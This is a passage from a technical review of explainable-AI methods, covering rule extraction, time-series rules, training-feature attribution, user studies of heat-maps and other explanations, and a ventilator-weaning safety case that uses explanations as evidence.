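| Blood donation | 0.93 (4.4) | 0.09 (2.2) | 0.71 (4.1) | 0.90 (5.6) |
| Home credit | 0.86 (14.0) | 0.20 (4.0) | 0.56 (14.0) | 0.89 (68.5) |
| Spam email | 0.87 (9.2) | 0.29 (8.4) | 0.45 (8.7) | 0.76 (21.7) |
| Wine | 0.66 (4.3) | – | 0.50 (4.3) | 0.87 (10.4) |
| Dry beans | 0.91 (34.5) | – | 0.80 (34.5) | 0.87 (64.0) |

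CFIRE beat the limited version of Anchors on 13 of the 14 datasets. Unlimited Anchors had a higher F1-score than CFIRE on eight datasets, but usually with many more rules. CFIRE failed to produce usable rules for every class on 13 of the 700 networks, compared with 564 for limited Anchors and 65 for unlimited Anchors.

CFIRE can use several attribution methods. It builds a complete rule set from each and keeps the one that best reproduces the model's decisions. These rule sets can give very different explanations yet reproduce the decisions almost equally well. For one blood-donation network, the rules built from LIME predict no donation if the amount given in the past is between 250 and 4,250. They predict a donation if the amount is between 1,250 and 8,500 and the last donation was one to four months ago. The rules built from Integrated Gradients predict a donation from the amount alone,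 and use the time since the last donation only to predict no donation. The F1-scores are 0.899 and 0.895, so fidelity gives almost no reason to prefer either rule set.

### Rules that contradict each other

A person who has given 2,000 in total and last donated three months ago satisfies both of the LIME-based rules above, which predict opposite outcomes. Rules can conflict because CFIRE builds them separately for each class. When they do, it applies the matching rule that was most accurate on the inputs used to build the rules.

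*Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) measured ambiguity as the share of inputs that match rules from more than one class. Ambiguity was often high even when fidelity was good. On the home credit data, rules built from KernelSHAP had an F1-score of 0.87, yet 79% of applicants matched rules for both outcomes. An applicant shown both rules would not know which one explained the decision.

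Their remedy is to remove rules after CFIRE has finished. They count how many inputs each rule decides, then remove the rules with the lowest counts for as long as accuracy stays within a chosen tolerance. The table gives the average changes over 14 datasets:

| Attributions used | Tolerance | Number of rules | Ambiguity | F1-score on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0% | −15.5% | −20.6% | −0.01% |
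| LIME | 0% | −7.6% | −9.0% | −0.01% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0% | −4.6% | −5.4% | +0.05% |
| KernelSHAP | 5% | −45.4% | −47.0% | −0.04% |
| LIME | 5% | −36.6% | −31.7% | −0.06% |
| Integrated Gradients | 5% | −31.1% | −32.3% | −0.09% |

Many of the rules were therefore unnecessary for prediction. Pruning did not help equally everywhere, and on one dataset 30–50% of inputs remained ambiguous.

A rule that adds little to accuracy may still matter for safety. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 street images show an outline and legs but no head. If the rule "outline and head" classifies every image with all three cues, then "outline and legs" classifies only those 10. Removing it lowers accuracy by 1%, well within a 5% tolerance. But someone who reads only the remaining rule would wrongly conclude that the detector misses everyone whose head is hidden. A reviewer should therefore look at the removed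 rules as well as the final set.

### Interval rules for time series

A heartbeat recording may have a hundred time steps, and a hundred separate attributions are hard to read. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) turns such attributions into rules about the signal's value at particular times. The method first keeps the time steps with the largest attributions, for example the top 10%. It then randomly varies the values at those steps together, runs the model on each altered series, and looks for a range at each step within which the predicted class stays the same. This gives rules such as "if the value at step 22 is between 0.15 and 0.97, and the value at step 23 is between 0.43 and 1.23, then class 0".

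A rule's coverage here is the share of test series that satisfy it, and its confidence is the share of those series that the model puts in the rule's class. An automatic search looks for settings of the method that give a high product of coverage and confidence, and it penalises rules with more than ten conditions. Mozolewski and colleagues say they chose the settings using results on the test set, which can make the reported figures too favourable.

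SHAP and LIME usually produce different rules for the same series, so PHAR can fuse them. Suppose one rule requires step 5 to be between 0 and 2 and step 9 to be between 1 and 3, and the other requires only that step 5 be between 1 and 4. PHAR offers six ways to combine them:

- **Intersection** keeps only the shared time steps and the narrowest range, so step 5 must be between 1 and 2.
- **Union** keeps every time step and the widest range, so step 5 must be between 0 and 4 and step 9 between 1 and 3.
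- **Weighted** selection keeps a time step if the methods that chose it have enough combined weight, based for instance on their confidence.
- **Lasso** fits a regression with a penalty that pushes the coefficients of less useful conditions to zero, then drops those conditions. One version does this for each series and another for all series at once.
- **Best** keeps the single rule with the highest score, usually confidence.

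The tests covered 43 datasets, but some methods were too slow on long series, and only 63% of the datasets had rules from at least two methods. Lasso, weighted selection and "best" improved on the rules they started from in scores that combine confidence and coverage. But combining methods generally did not improve these scores significantly over Anchors alone. Union increased the average number of conditions from 23.6 to 42.6, far more than most people can follow.

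The rules generated for one heartbeat in the ECG200 dataset show why confidence alone is a poor basis for choosing between them. The Anchors rule has two conditions, 0.90 confidence and 20% coverage, while the SHAP rule has 14 conditions, 1.00 confidence and 2% coverage. The study kept 50 of the dataset's 200 heartbeats for testing, so 2% is a single heartbeat, presumably the one being explained. The "best" option selected a LIME rule with the same confidence and coverage as the SHAP rule. A rule that fits only one case automatically has perfect confidence, so selecting on confidence favours rules that apply to almost no other cases.

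### Attributions inside training examples

Training-feature attribution combines influence estimates with heat-maps to show which parts of a training item affected an output. It calculates how the item's influence would change if each of its words or pixels changed slightly. An influence estimate alone identifies only the item as a whole, and a heat-map on the test input cannot show where the model learned to use a feature.

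In a linear model the calculation is exact. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, consider a model with two features in which every training point but one has a second feature of zero. The exception is (0, c). For a test point (0, t), the prediction is

t · c² / (c² + λ)

where λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With c = 2, t = 1 and λ = 1, the prediction is 0.8. An influence method traces all of it to the one exceptional training point, and the joined method traces it further, to that point's second feature.

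*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) joins the two kinds of attribution to find misleading patterns in text datasets. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, relying partly on ratings such as "8/10" in the text. Reversing the rating changed the prediction for 34% of the test reviews. Integrated Gradients on the test review put a number among its top five words in 78% of cases. The joined methods did so in 48% to 99% of cases, depending on which two methods they combined, so joining did not always help.

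The advantage is clearer when the test input cannot reveal the pattern. Some language models wrongly predict that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. In the test pairs for this fault, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so highlighting any word in it looks like evidence of overlap. The training pairs also contain unshared words. In them, joined methods based on similarity picked a shared word first in 72–81% of cases, compared with 38–40% for joined methods based on influence and 17% for random choice.

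Pezeshkpour and colleagues also planted false clues in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them:

| Explanation | Clue found | Average time | Average number of model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 8.0 min | 6.4 |
| Attribution on the test review | 31.6% | 8.2 min | 22.1 |
| Attribution inside influential training reviews | 47.0% | 10.1 min | 28.6 |

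The joined method beat attribution alone by 15 percentage points. This is encouraging but uncertain with nine participants, and part of the lead may come from the extra time and model runs. The method also needs test cases that the model gets wrong because of the pattern, and someone has to collect those first.

Bacha and George added a red square to every training picture of a sheep and to no picture of a cow. The trained network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. In such a picture, GradCAM highlighted the sheep, since there was no square. The combined method highlighted the square in the most influential training image.

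They also tested the method numerically on CIFAR-10. They kept only the top 20% of a training image's pixels, trained the network for one more step on that image, and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. The difference was statistically significant when they kept up to 60% of the pixels. However, they calculated this as if the 1,000 image pairs were independent, although each test image appears in 20 of them. A single training step is also a much weaker test than retraining without the highlighted pixels.

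*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) fits a surrogate whose output is a sum of contributions from training items, then uses layer-wise relevance propagation to divide each contribution among the features of both the training item and the test input. The resulting scores explain the surrogate's output, so they explain the original model only as well as the surrogate matches it.

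### From highlighted words to written explanations

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis of six papers, studies three forms of explanation: highlights, which are attributions on text; natural language explanations, which are free-text reasons for an answer; and chain-of-thought reasoning, which is the steps a model writes before its answer. Only highlights are normally post-hoc.

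The thesis first compares highlights of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. Pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but single words did best on comprehensiveness, which tests whether removing the highlighted text lowers the model's confidence. Among the phrase pairs, those that agreed more with human annotators tended to score lower on comprehensiveness. A further experiment used documents that contradicted what the models had learned in training. Common attribution methods were poor at showing which document an answer came from, even when they scored well on faithfulness.

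Two of the papers use highlights to guide written explanations. G-TEx represents the highlights as a graph and trains the language model further to use them when it writes. CLUE explains why a model is uncertain about a factual claim. It finds pairs of phrases in which the claim and the evidence agree or conflict, then guides the model to discuss them, either through the prompt or by directing its attention to those phrases.

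Experimenters measured G-TEx's faithfulness with a counterfactual test, in which they inserted a word that changed the model's answer and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. The test for CLUE used changes in the model's uncertainty instead. Both methods produced more faithful explanations than their baselines, but G-TEx's gains varied with the task and the type of highlight. CLUE's attention version was more faithful than its prompt version, but people found the prompt version more helpful. G-TEx also trains the model, so its explanations describe the retrained model rather than one a developer may already have deployed.

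Sun and colleagues trained three models to improve one faithfulness score for chain-of-thought reasoning at a time, then measured the other scores. Some scores measure whether altering the input or the written steps changes the answer. A second kind is based on removing the knowledge stated in a step from the model's parameters. Improving one score of the first kind usually did not improve the others of that kind, while training on the second kind gave more consistent gains. The thesis concludes that the scores measure different properties.

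### Showing several explanations side by side

Showing explanations separately avoids forcing them into one format. *Toward trustworthy AI with integrative explainable AI frameworks* (Finzel, 2025) describes a design for judging how deeply a tumour has grown into surrounding tissue. Written rules describe where the types of tissue lie relative to each other, and highlighted images show the structures that the model used. The user can move between one patient's sample and the rules for all samples, and ask follow-up questions. A pathologist can compare the rules with medical classification systems, which would be hard with a heat-map alone.

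Jia and colleagues also use three families of explanation in their hospital case. The difficulty with this design is that the reader has to reconcile the explanations. For the pedestrian detector, a screen might show the leave-one-out attribution (2, 0, 0) next to a counterfactual that removes the head and legs. Both are correct, but a hurried reader may think one is wrong.

### Using one explanation to check another

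An engineer can check leave-one-out attributions against counterfactuals by applying both to the same change. Each counterfactual specifies some cues to remove. The engineer adds up the attributions of those cues and compares the total with the fall in the score when they are removed. The two match for the outline but not for the head and legs, where the attributions total 0 and the score falls by 1. The head and legs are redundant, so removing only one of them leaves the score unchanged and leave-one-out gives each an attribution of 0. The same counterfactual also refutes the rule "alarm if there is an outline", since the alarm stops while the outline is still there.

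The Shapley attribution passes both tests, but it would fail if the engineer removed only the head. Counterfactuals test only the changes that reverse a decision, so the engineer should also test some changes that do not.

Mozolewski and colleagues use a weaker check for PHAR's rules, showing where a heartbeat from the opposite class breaks the rule. This helps an expert see what the rule requires, but almost any heartbeat breaks a rule that covers only 2% of the test set. A stronger test would change the original heartbeat only at the time steps in the rule and run the model again.

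Another approach is to treat one family as the reference for another. Islam, Weber and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, judge SHAP and LIME on a model that predicts flight delays. Their reference comes from case-based reasoning, which makes predictions from similar past cases. It multiplies each feature's value by a learned weight, then rescales the results by

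γ = prediction / Σ_j x_j ω_j

so that they add up to the prediction. Here x_j is the value of feature j and ω_j is its weight. They supported the reference by deleting features and observing how the predictions changed.

Such a reference can still be wrong for a model with interactions. For example, the weights (2, 0.5, 0.5) for the detector's cues reproduce its Shapley attribution when all three cues are present. For an image with only an outline and a head, the score is 3 and the weighted sum is 2.5, so γ is 1.2 and the reference attribution is (2.4, 0.6, 0). Leave-one-out and Shapley values both give (2, 1, 0), which correctly predicts the effect of every removal from this image. An evaluator who trusted the reference would score both methods too low.

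### Errors that pass down the chain

When one method uses another's output, it usually cannot recover what the first method missed. For the detector's three alarm inputs, leave-one-out gives (2, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). The head and the legs now appear in only one list each. If CFIRE again requires a group to recur in two lists, only the outline remains, and the rule becomes "alarm if there is an outline". Every later step worked as designed, but the rule is wrong for the pedestrian who is behind the parked car with an umbrella hiding their head.

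Real systems also carry errors from their component methods into the combined explanation. Sun reports that incomplete phrase pairs led to incomplete written explanations in CLUE, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that their combined method inherits the known problems of both its parts. A fluent sentence or a tidy rule can make such errors harder to notice because it leaves out the uncertainty in the original numbers.

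Related methods can share a flaw. In the CFIRE experiments, KernelSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all used the average of the training data as their baseline. If that average was an unrealistic input, all three could be wrong in the same direction. Suppose three attribution methods each miss a redundant cue in 10% of images. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it in only 0.1% of images. But a heat-map, a rule and a written explanation derived from just one of these methods' attributions would all miss it in 10%.

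A safety reviewer who receives three matching explanations needs to know which methods, baselines and data produced each one. For the detector, a heat-map, a rule and a sentence based on leave-one-out could all show the outline as the only cue that matters. Running the detector on an image with only an outline would reveal that all three are wrong.

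## Studies of people who work from explanations

An explanation can affect a safety decision only through the person who reads it. An engineer may draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate attribution, or hardly look at it. To measure how explanations affect people's judgements, researchers give them to only some participants and compare the two groups. Both groups should see the model's output, because otherwise a benefit of the model's advice looks like a benefit of the explanation.

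### Predicting the model's output

People who understand a model should be able to predict what it will do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants. During training, participants studied images together with a classifier's predictions and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the classifier's output on new images without maps, so they could not read the answer off the explanation. One control group trained without maps, and another trained with maps that marked visually striking areas and did not depend on the classifier.

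There were three classifiers. One told huskies from wolves by the background, another sorted leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the third classified ImageNet photographs, half of which it got wrong. The table gives the participants' accuracy in the last of three sessions:

| Maps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
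| Unrelated to the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| GradCAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |

GradCAM improved accuracy by 21 percentage points on huskies and wolves. On ImageNet, no method beat training without maps on average over the three sessions. With about 30 people per group, the smaller differences are uncertain, but the contrast between the tasks is large. A map shows which part of the image the classifier used, which is enough if the classifier relied on the snow, but helps less when the reader also has to work out what the classifier responded to inside the highlighted area.

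None of the faithfulness scores that Colin and colleagues examined predicted when a method would help people, so a good deletion score is not evidence that an engineer will understand the model better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which retells these experiments, concludes that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the unrelated maps reduced accuracy by 10 points on ImageNet and made little difference on the other two tasks.

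*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two kinds of surrogate for small neural networks that classified mushrooms or wines by six attributes. Some of the 340 participants saw a decision tree (rules) and others saw a linear model (weights). A hybrid group saw one or the other, chosen at random for each trial. The explanation was visible on some trials, and on others participants had to rely on what they had learned.

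Participants who could see the tree predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines, compared with 63.9% for both when they couldn't see it. Weights were easier to remember, and people who had learned them scored 72.3% on wines with no explanation in view. But on mushrooms, where the network's behaviour was less linear, people looking at the weights scored only 65.6%.

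Participants also had to reverse the network's decision by changing one attribute. They found this much harder. On wines, they succeeded in 43.6% of trials when shown weights and 26.8% when shown rules. A safety reviewer often needs this second skill. Someone who can predict that the pedestrian detector will raise an alarm for a fully visible person may still not realise that hiding the head and legs together would prevent the alarm.

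The hybrid group predicted no better with an explanation in view than without one. This is weak evidence against combining explanations, because participants never saw the rules and the weights side by side. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much people would have learned from the network's answers alone. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded a further 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the results apply to people who already understood the format.

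### Finding a shortcut nobody mentioned

A reviewer usually doesn't know what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, reproduced this situation with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants assessed dog breed classifiers, some of which were normal and others of which relied on a planted signal, such as a text tag in the image. A classifier counted as faulty if adding the signal to pictures it had assigned to other breeds changed its answer to the breed associated with it more than 85% of the time.

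The researchers warned one group about possible false signals and told the other nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, TCAV scores or only the predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a model's output responds to a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example images. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

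| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Explanations were still of some use without a warning, when the median rating for the faulty model was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with predictions alone. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median was also a point lower than for the normal model. People who saw influential training images gave both models a 3, which suggests that they were cautious in general and had not detected the fault. Even the lower ratings were only neutral, which is unlikely to stop the release of a model whose predictions a text tag can change so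 easily.

The way the methods work explains much of this. An attribution map can highlight the tag only if the reviewer inspects a picture that contains one. Influential training images have the same limitation, and with TCAV, the reviewer must think to test for the tag as a concept. When the signal was a blurred background, the attribution maps did not show it clearly even in pictures that contained it.

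The maps also raised false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues gave normal models pictures with the tag added, the maps often highlighted it. Their similarity to the map expected from a model that relied on the tag ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. So a reviewer who notices a highlighted tag still has to remove it and run the model again. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues from computed comparisons that some methods can reveal unknown shortcuts, but does not test whether people would notice them.

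Colin and colleagues' participants did much better with huskies and wolves, although they also had to work out the rule themselves. The shortcut in that task was the background, which is present in every photograph, and there were only two classes. A reviewer would have far fewer chances to notice a shortcut that appears in one street image in a thousand.

### Accepting or overruling an answer

The clearest positive results come from experts inspecting images. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports one experiment in which 48 workers at a Siemens factory looked for defects in circuit boards and another in which 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat-map. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracy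 on images with a defect or lesion and the accuracy on images without one.

| Measure | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat-map | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heat-map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI answers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

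The heat-maps improved balanced accuracy by 7.7 points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points in radiology (1.1 to 8.3). They didn't slow anyone down. Online participants with no factory experience also gained 6.3 points on the circuit boards. Many of the workers with heat-maps did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

The radiologists' gain has a less reassuring side. They found no more lesions with the heat-maps, so the whole improvement came from raising fewer false alarms. They also overruled fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, a the share of its right answers that people follow, and r the share of its wrong answers that they overrule. In a yes/no task, their accuracy is

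accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · r

The AI's published detection rates imply that it was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, so p is 0.9. The radiologists' overall accuracy was then about 71% without heat-maps and 79% with them, although r fell from 57.7% to 50.8%. The fall in r is uncertain because it is based on only five X-rays, but the formula shows why overall accuracy can rise while r falls. If a safety case relies on a person to catch the model's mistakes, the reviewer needs to see r separately.

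A gain in performance does not show that the explanation is faithful, either. The factory heat-maps marked areas that differed from a faultless product, and a worker could check whether the marked component was missing. Any map that marked the same component would have helped as much, even if it did not represent the AI's calculation.

Heat-maps do not always help experts much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant, and part of it could be due to practice, since the reading with maps came after two earlier readings.

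### Clinicians with a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of wrong AI advice in a 2023 trial, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician was meant to judge two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heat-maps of the chest X-rays.

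Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat-maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 points with heat-maps. Adding heat-maps to the biased model therefore improved accuracy by about 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point improvement would have offset less than two thirds of the 11.3-point drop.

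One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat-map highlighted the bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs, so anyone who knew how to read the map could see the fault. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour's explanation is that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A faithful map of an irrelevant feature helps little if the reader doesn't treat it as a reason to doubt the model's answer.

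Senoner and colleagues suggest that biased models may also have reduced participants' trust in the AI generally, which could explain why the heat-maps added only 1.5 points to the standard model's advice. If so, the trial underestimates the benefit of explanations for a good model, though this would not improve the result for the biased model.

### Over-reliance and confirmation

Over-reliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, and the mere presence of an explanation can encourage it. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people trusted predictions more readily when given an explanation, often without examining it carefully. They also warn of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes, especially when developers judge explanations of their own systems.

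A map that looks right is weak evidence if a faulty model would often produce one too. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that the pedestrian detector is sound. A sound detector's map highlights the pedestrian 95% of the time, and a faulty detector's map does so 80% of the time. After seeing such a map, the engineer should raise the probability only to

0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 83%

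If faulty detectors produced such maps only 10% of the time, the answer would be about 97%. An engineer who takes a plausible map as proof assumes this second case without checking it. The first case is realistic because the edge detector outlines pedestrians without using the network. The engineer can find out which case applies by looking at maps from detectors with known faults.

The type of explanation also affects reliance. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, divided 288 online participants into six groups and had each participant decide on eight loan applications. One group had no AI, and another saw only the AI's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy. The other four also saw an explanation based on examples, features, rules or counterfactuals.

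Neither feature-based explanations (p = 0.035) nor counterfactuals (p = 0.015) improved accuracy significantly at the study's strict threshold of 0.01, though a modest benefit from feature-based explanations remains possible. An exploratory analysis that separated right from wrong AI predictions did find a significant gain from counterfactuals, with signs that the gain was smaller when the AI was right. Yet participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature-based explanations, so how well users say they understand an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them decide.

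The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. The odds that participants followed the AI's answer were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high as when it was low. Cau and Spano also describe an earlier stock-trading study in which, when the AI was confident but wrong, people over-relied on it more if they saw examples than if they saw features or rules. A study of explanations should therefore keep the displayed confidence the same across groups.

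Explanations can also raise people's own confidence. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), a study of business process forecasts, reports that participants became more confident after seeing feature importance or rules, but not after seeing counterfactuals. It attributes some losses in performance to over-reliance on the prediction.

### How close the studies come to a safety review

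None of these experiments recruited safety assessors. Loan applications and mushrooms are convenient subjects because online participants can understand them, but those participants have little at stake and no professional routine for challenging a model. The radiologists and hospital clinicians are better stand-ins for operators, who judge one case at a time. An assessor judges a model before release, usually has more time, and can run further tests. Adebayo and colleagues' task is the closest to this, but it used a dog classifier, which has no hazards to analyse.

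Some studies leave out the cases that matter most for safety. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit for clinicians, but its participants received only correct advice. Anyone who accepted every answer would get a perfect score, so the study cannot detect over-reliance. The review of medical imaging rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight compared counterfactuals with LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, using 118 participants who were not medical experts. Counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but greater trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

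There is even less direct evidence on combined explanations. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 58 studies that used feature importance, 36 of which used no other type of explanation. It found 14 studies that used examples, seven of which also used feature importance. When participants see two types together, researchers can tell whether the second one helped only if another group sees just the first.

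A more relevant experiment would give trained assessors a set of pedestrian detectors, some with hidden faults, and ask which ones they would approve. Two groups would have test results and be free to run the detectors, but only one would also have explanations. The main results would be how many faulty detectors each group approved and how many sound ones it rejected. For a fair comparison, both groups would need the same amount of time, because reading heat-maps takes time that assessors could use to run the detectors on cases such as people with umbrellas.

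## Explanations as evidence in worked safety cases

A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Jia and colleagues built part of one for a neural network that predicts when an intensive-care patient can come off a ventilator. They used influence functions, attributions and counterfactuals as evidence, so their work shows in detail what explanations can support and where they are insufficient.

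### Taking a patient off a ventilator

Patients who cannot breathe unaided need a tube in the windpipe, and doctors call its removal extubation. If they remove the tube too early, the patient may urgently need it back, but waiting too long leaves the patient in discomfort and at risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is therefore a timely prediction of readiness for extubation.

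The network takes 25 features from a patient's record, such as heart rate and ventilator settings, and predicts whether the patient will be ready within the next hour. Jia and colleagues compared six types of model by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The convolutional network they chose had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, 0.826 for a support vector machine, 0.808 for a decision tree, 0.784 for a simpler neural network and 0.748 for a random forest.

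They accept that an intrinsically interpretable model is preferable if it performs about as well. Here the best interpretable model was almost 0.1 behind, so they kept the network and used post-hoc explanations to make up for its opacity.

### The argument as claims, reasons and evidence

Jia and colleagues draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which claims branch into smaller claims until each one ends in evidence. The top claim is that the model meets the timeliness requirement. It branches into claims about the data, the choice of algorithm, the training, and verification and validation. They leave the claims about data quality and software correctness undeveloped, and the notation marks these gaps openly. The explanations support four claims:

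| Claim | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement | Training on patients whose extubation failed made a prediction worse | Influence estimates for one test patient |
| The model relies on clinically valid factors | The most important features match clinical knowledge | DeepLIFT ranking, a published weaning checklist and clinicians' opinions |
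| The attribution method is a reasonable choice | It avoids two known weaknesses of gradients | Written reasons |
| The model is robust | Many features must change before the prediction does | Three counterfactuals for one patient |

### Which patients to train on

Extubation counts as a failure if the patient needs the breathing tube again within 48 hours. Premature removal may be one cause, so records of failed extubations could train a network to classify patients as ready when they are not. Jia and colleagues trained one network with these records and one without them, and found only a slight difference in accuracy.

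Jia and colleagues then randomly picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without failed extubations correctly predicted that the patient still needed the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it. They used influence functions to estimate which training records had helped or harmed the incorrect prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful records came from patients whose extubation had failed. Among the most influential records from that group, more were harmful than helpful, so they excluded the group from training.

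The medical reasoning is sensible, but one patient adds little support for it. Since the two networks were almost equally accurate, there were probably nearly as many patients for whom only the second network was right, and one of those cases might have supported the opposite decision. The count of three out of 15 is also hard to interpret without knowing how common such records were. If they made up a fifth of the training data, a random list of 15 would include about three.

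A more direct test would compare the two networks on all the test patients, counting premature and late predictions separately. It should include patients whose extubation failed, because a hospital cannot identify them in advance.

### A ranking that clinicians recognise

DeepLIFT's importance scores, averaged over the whole dataset, were highest for the patient's sedation score, the fraction of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator mode, the peak pressure during a breath, and the pressure the ventilator maintains at the end of a breath (PEEP). Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Jia and colleagues found that this ranking agreed with the weaning checklist and with what clinicians expected.

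This agreement makes the ranking plausible but does not show that it is faithful to the network. The argument has no separate claim about faithfulness. The closest is that DeepLIFT is a reasonable choice because it handles sudden jumps in the gradient and still gives credit where a function has flattened out. These are good reasons to prefer DeepLIFT to a plain gradient, but they are not a test of its output on this network. Randomising the network's weights or removing the top-ranked features would have tested that output.

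DeepLIFT's baseline makes the low scores particularly hard to interpret. The baseline sets every feature to its minimum in the dataset, and DeepLIFT assigns zero attribution to any feature whose value equals the baseline. If the data code gender as 0 or 1, every patient with a 0 gets zero attribution for gender. Averaging can also hide an effect, because positive and negative contributions cancel if the average keeps their signs. An engineer could check whether gender matters by changing the entry in each record and running the network again.

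Even a faithful feature ranking could reassure clinicians for the wrong reason. Staff choose the ventilator mode, and they may change it because they are already preparing to remove the tube. The network's output might then reflect their plans rather than the patient's condition, and the ranking would look just as sensible. The ranking also shows only which features matter, not how they affect the output. The sedation score could still rank first if the network treated heavy sedation as a sign of readiness.

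### Three counterfactuals for one patient

To test robustness, Jia and colleagues used DiCE, a program that searches for several different counterfactuals at once. They applied it to a 78-year-old woman for whom the network's output was 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. DiCE could not change fixed features such as age. The table shows what it did change:

| Feature | Patient | Counterfactual 1 | Counterfactual 2 | Counterfactual 3 |
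|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous breathing trial | No result | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| PEEP setting | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ventilator mode | CMV/Assist/AutoFlow | PCV+ | SIMV/PSV | SIMV/PSV |
| Inspired oxygen | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Spontaneous breathing rate | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Other features changed | – | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total features changed | – | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Network output | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

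Jia and colleagues conclude that at least five features must change to reverse the prediction, which they take as a sign of robustness for this patient. However, finding three counterfactuals does not rule out one with fewer changes. All three change the breathing trial, the PEEP setting and the ventilator mode. The third also makes two small changes, lowering blood oxygen saturation from 98 to 96 and raising the volume of each breath from 541 to 560. Running the network once more without those two changes would show whether it still predicts readiness. If it does, the minimum is three features or fewer.

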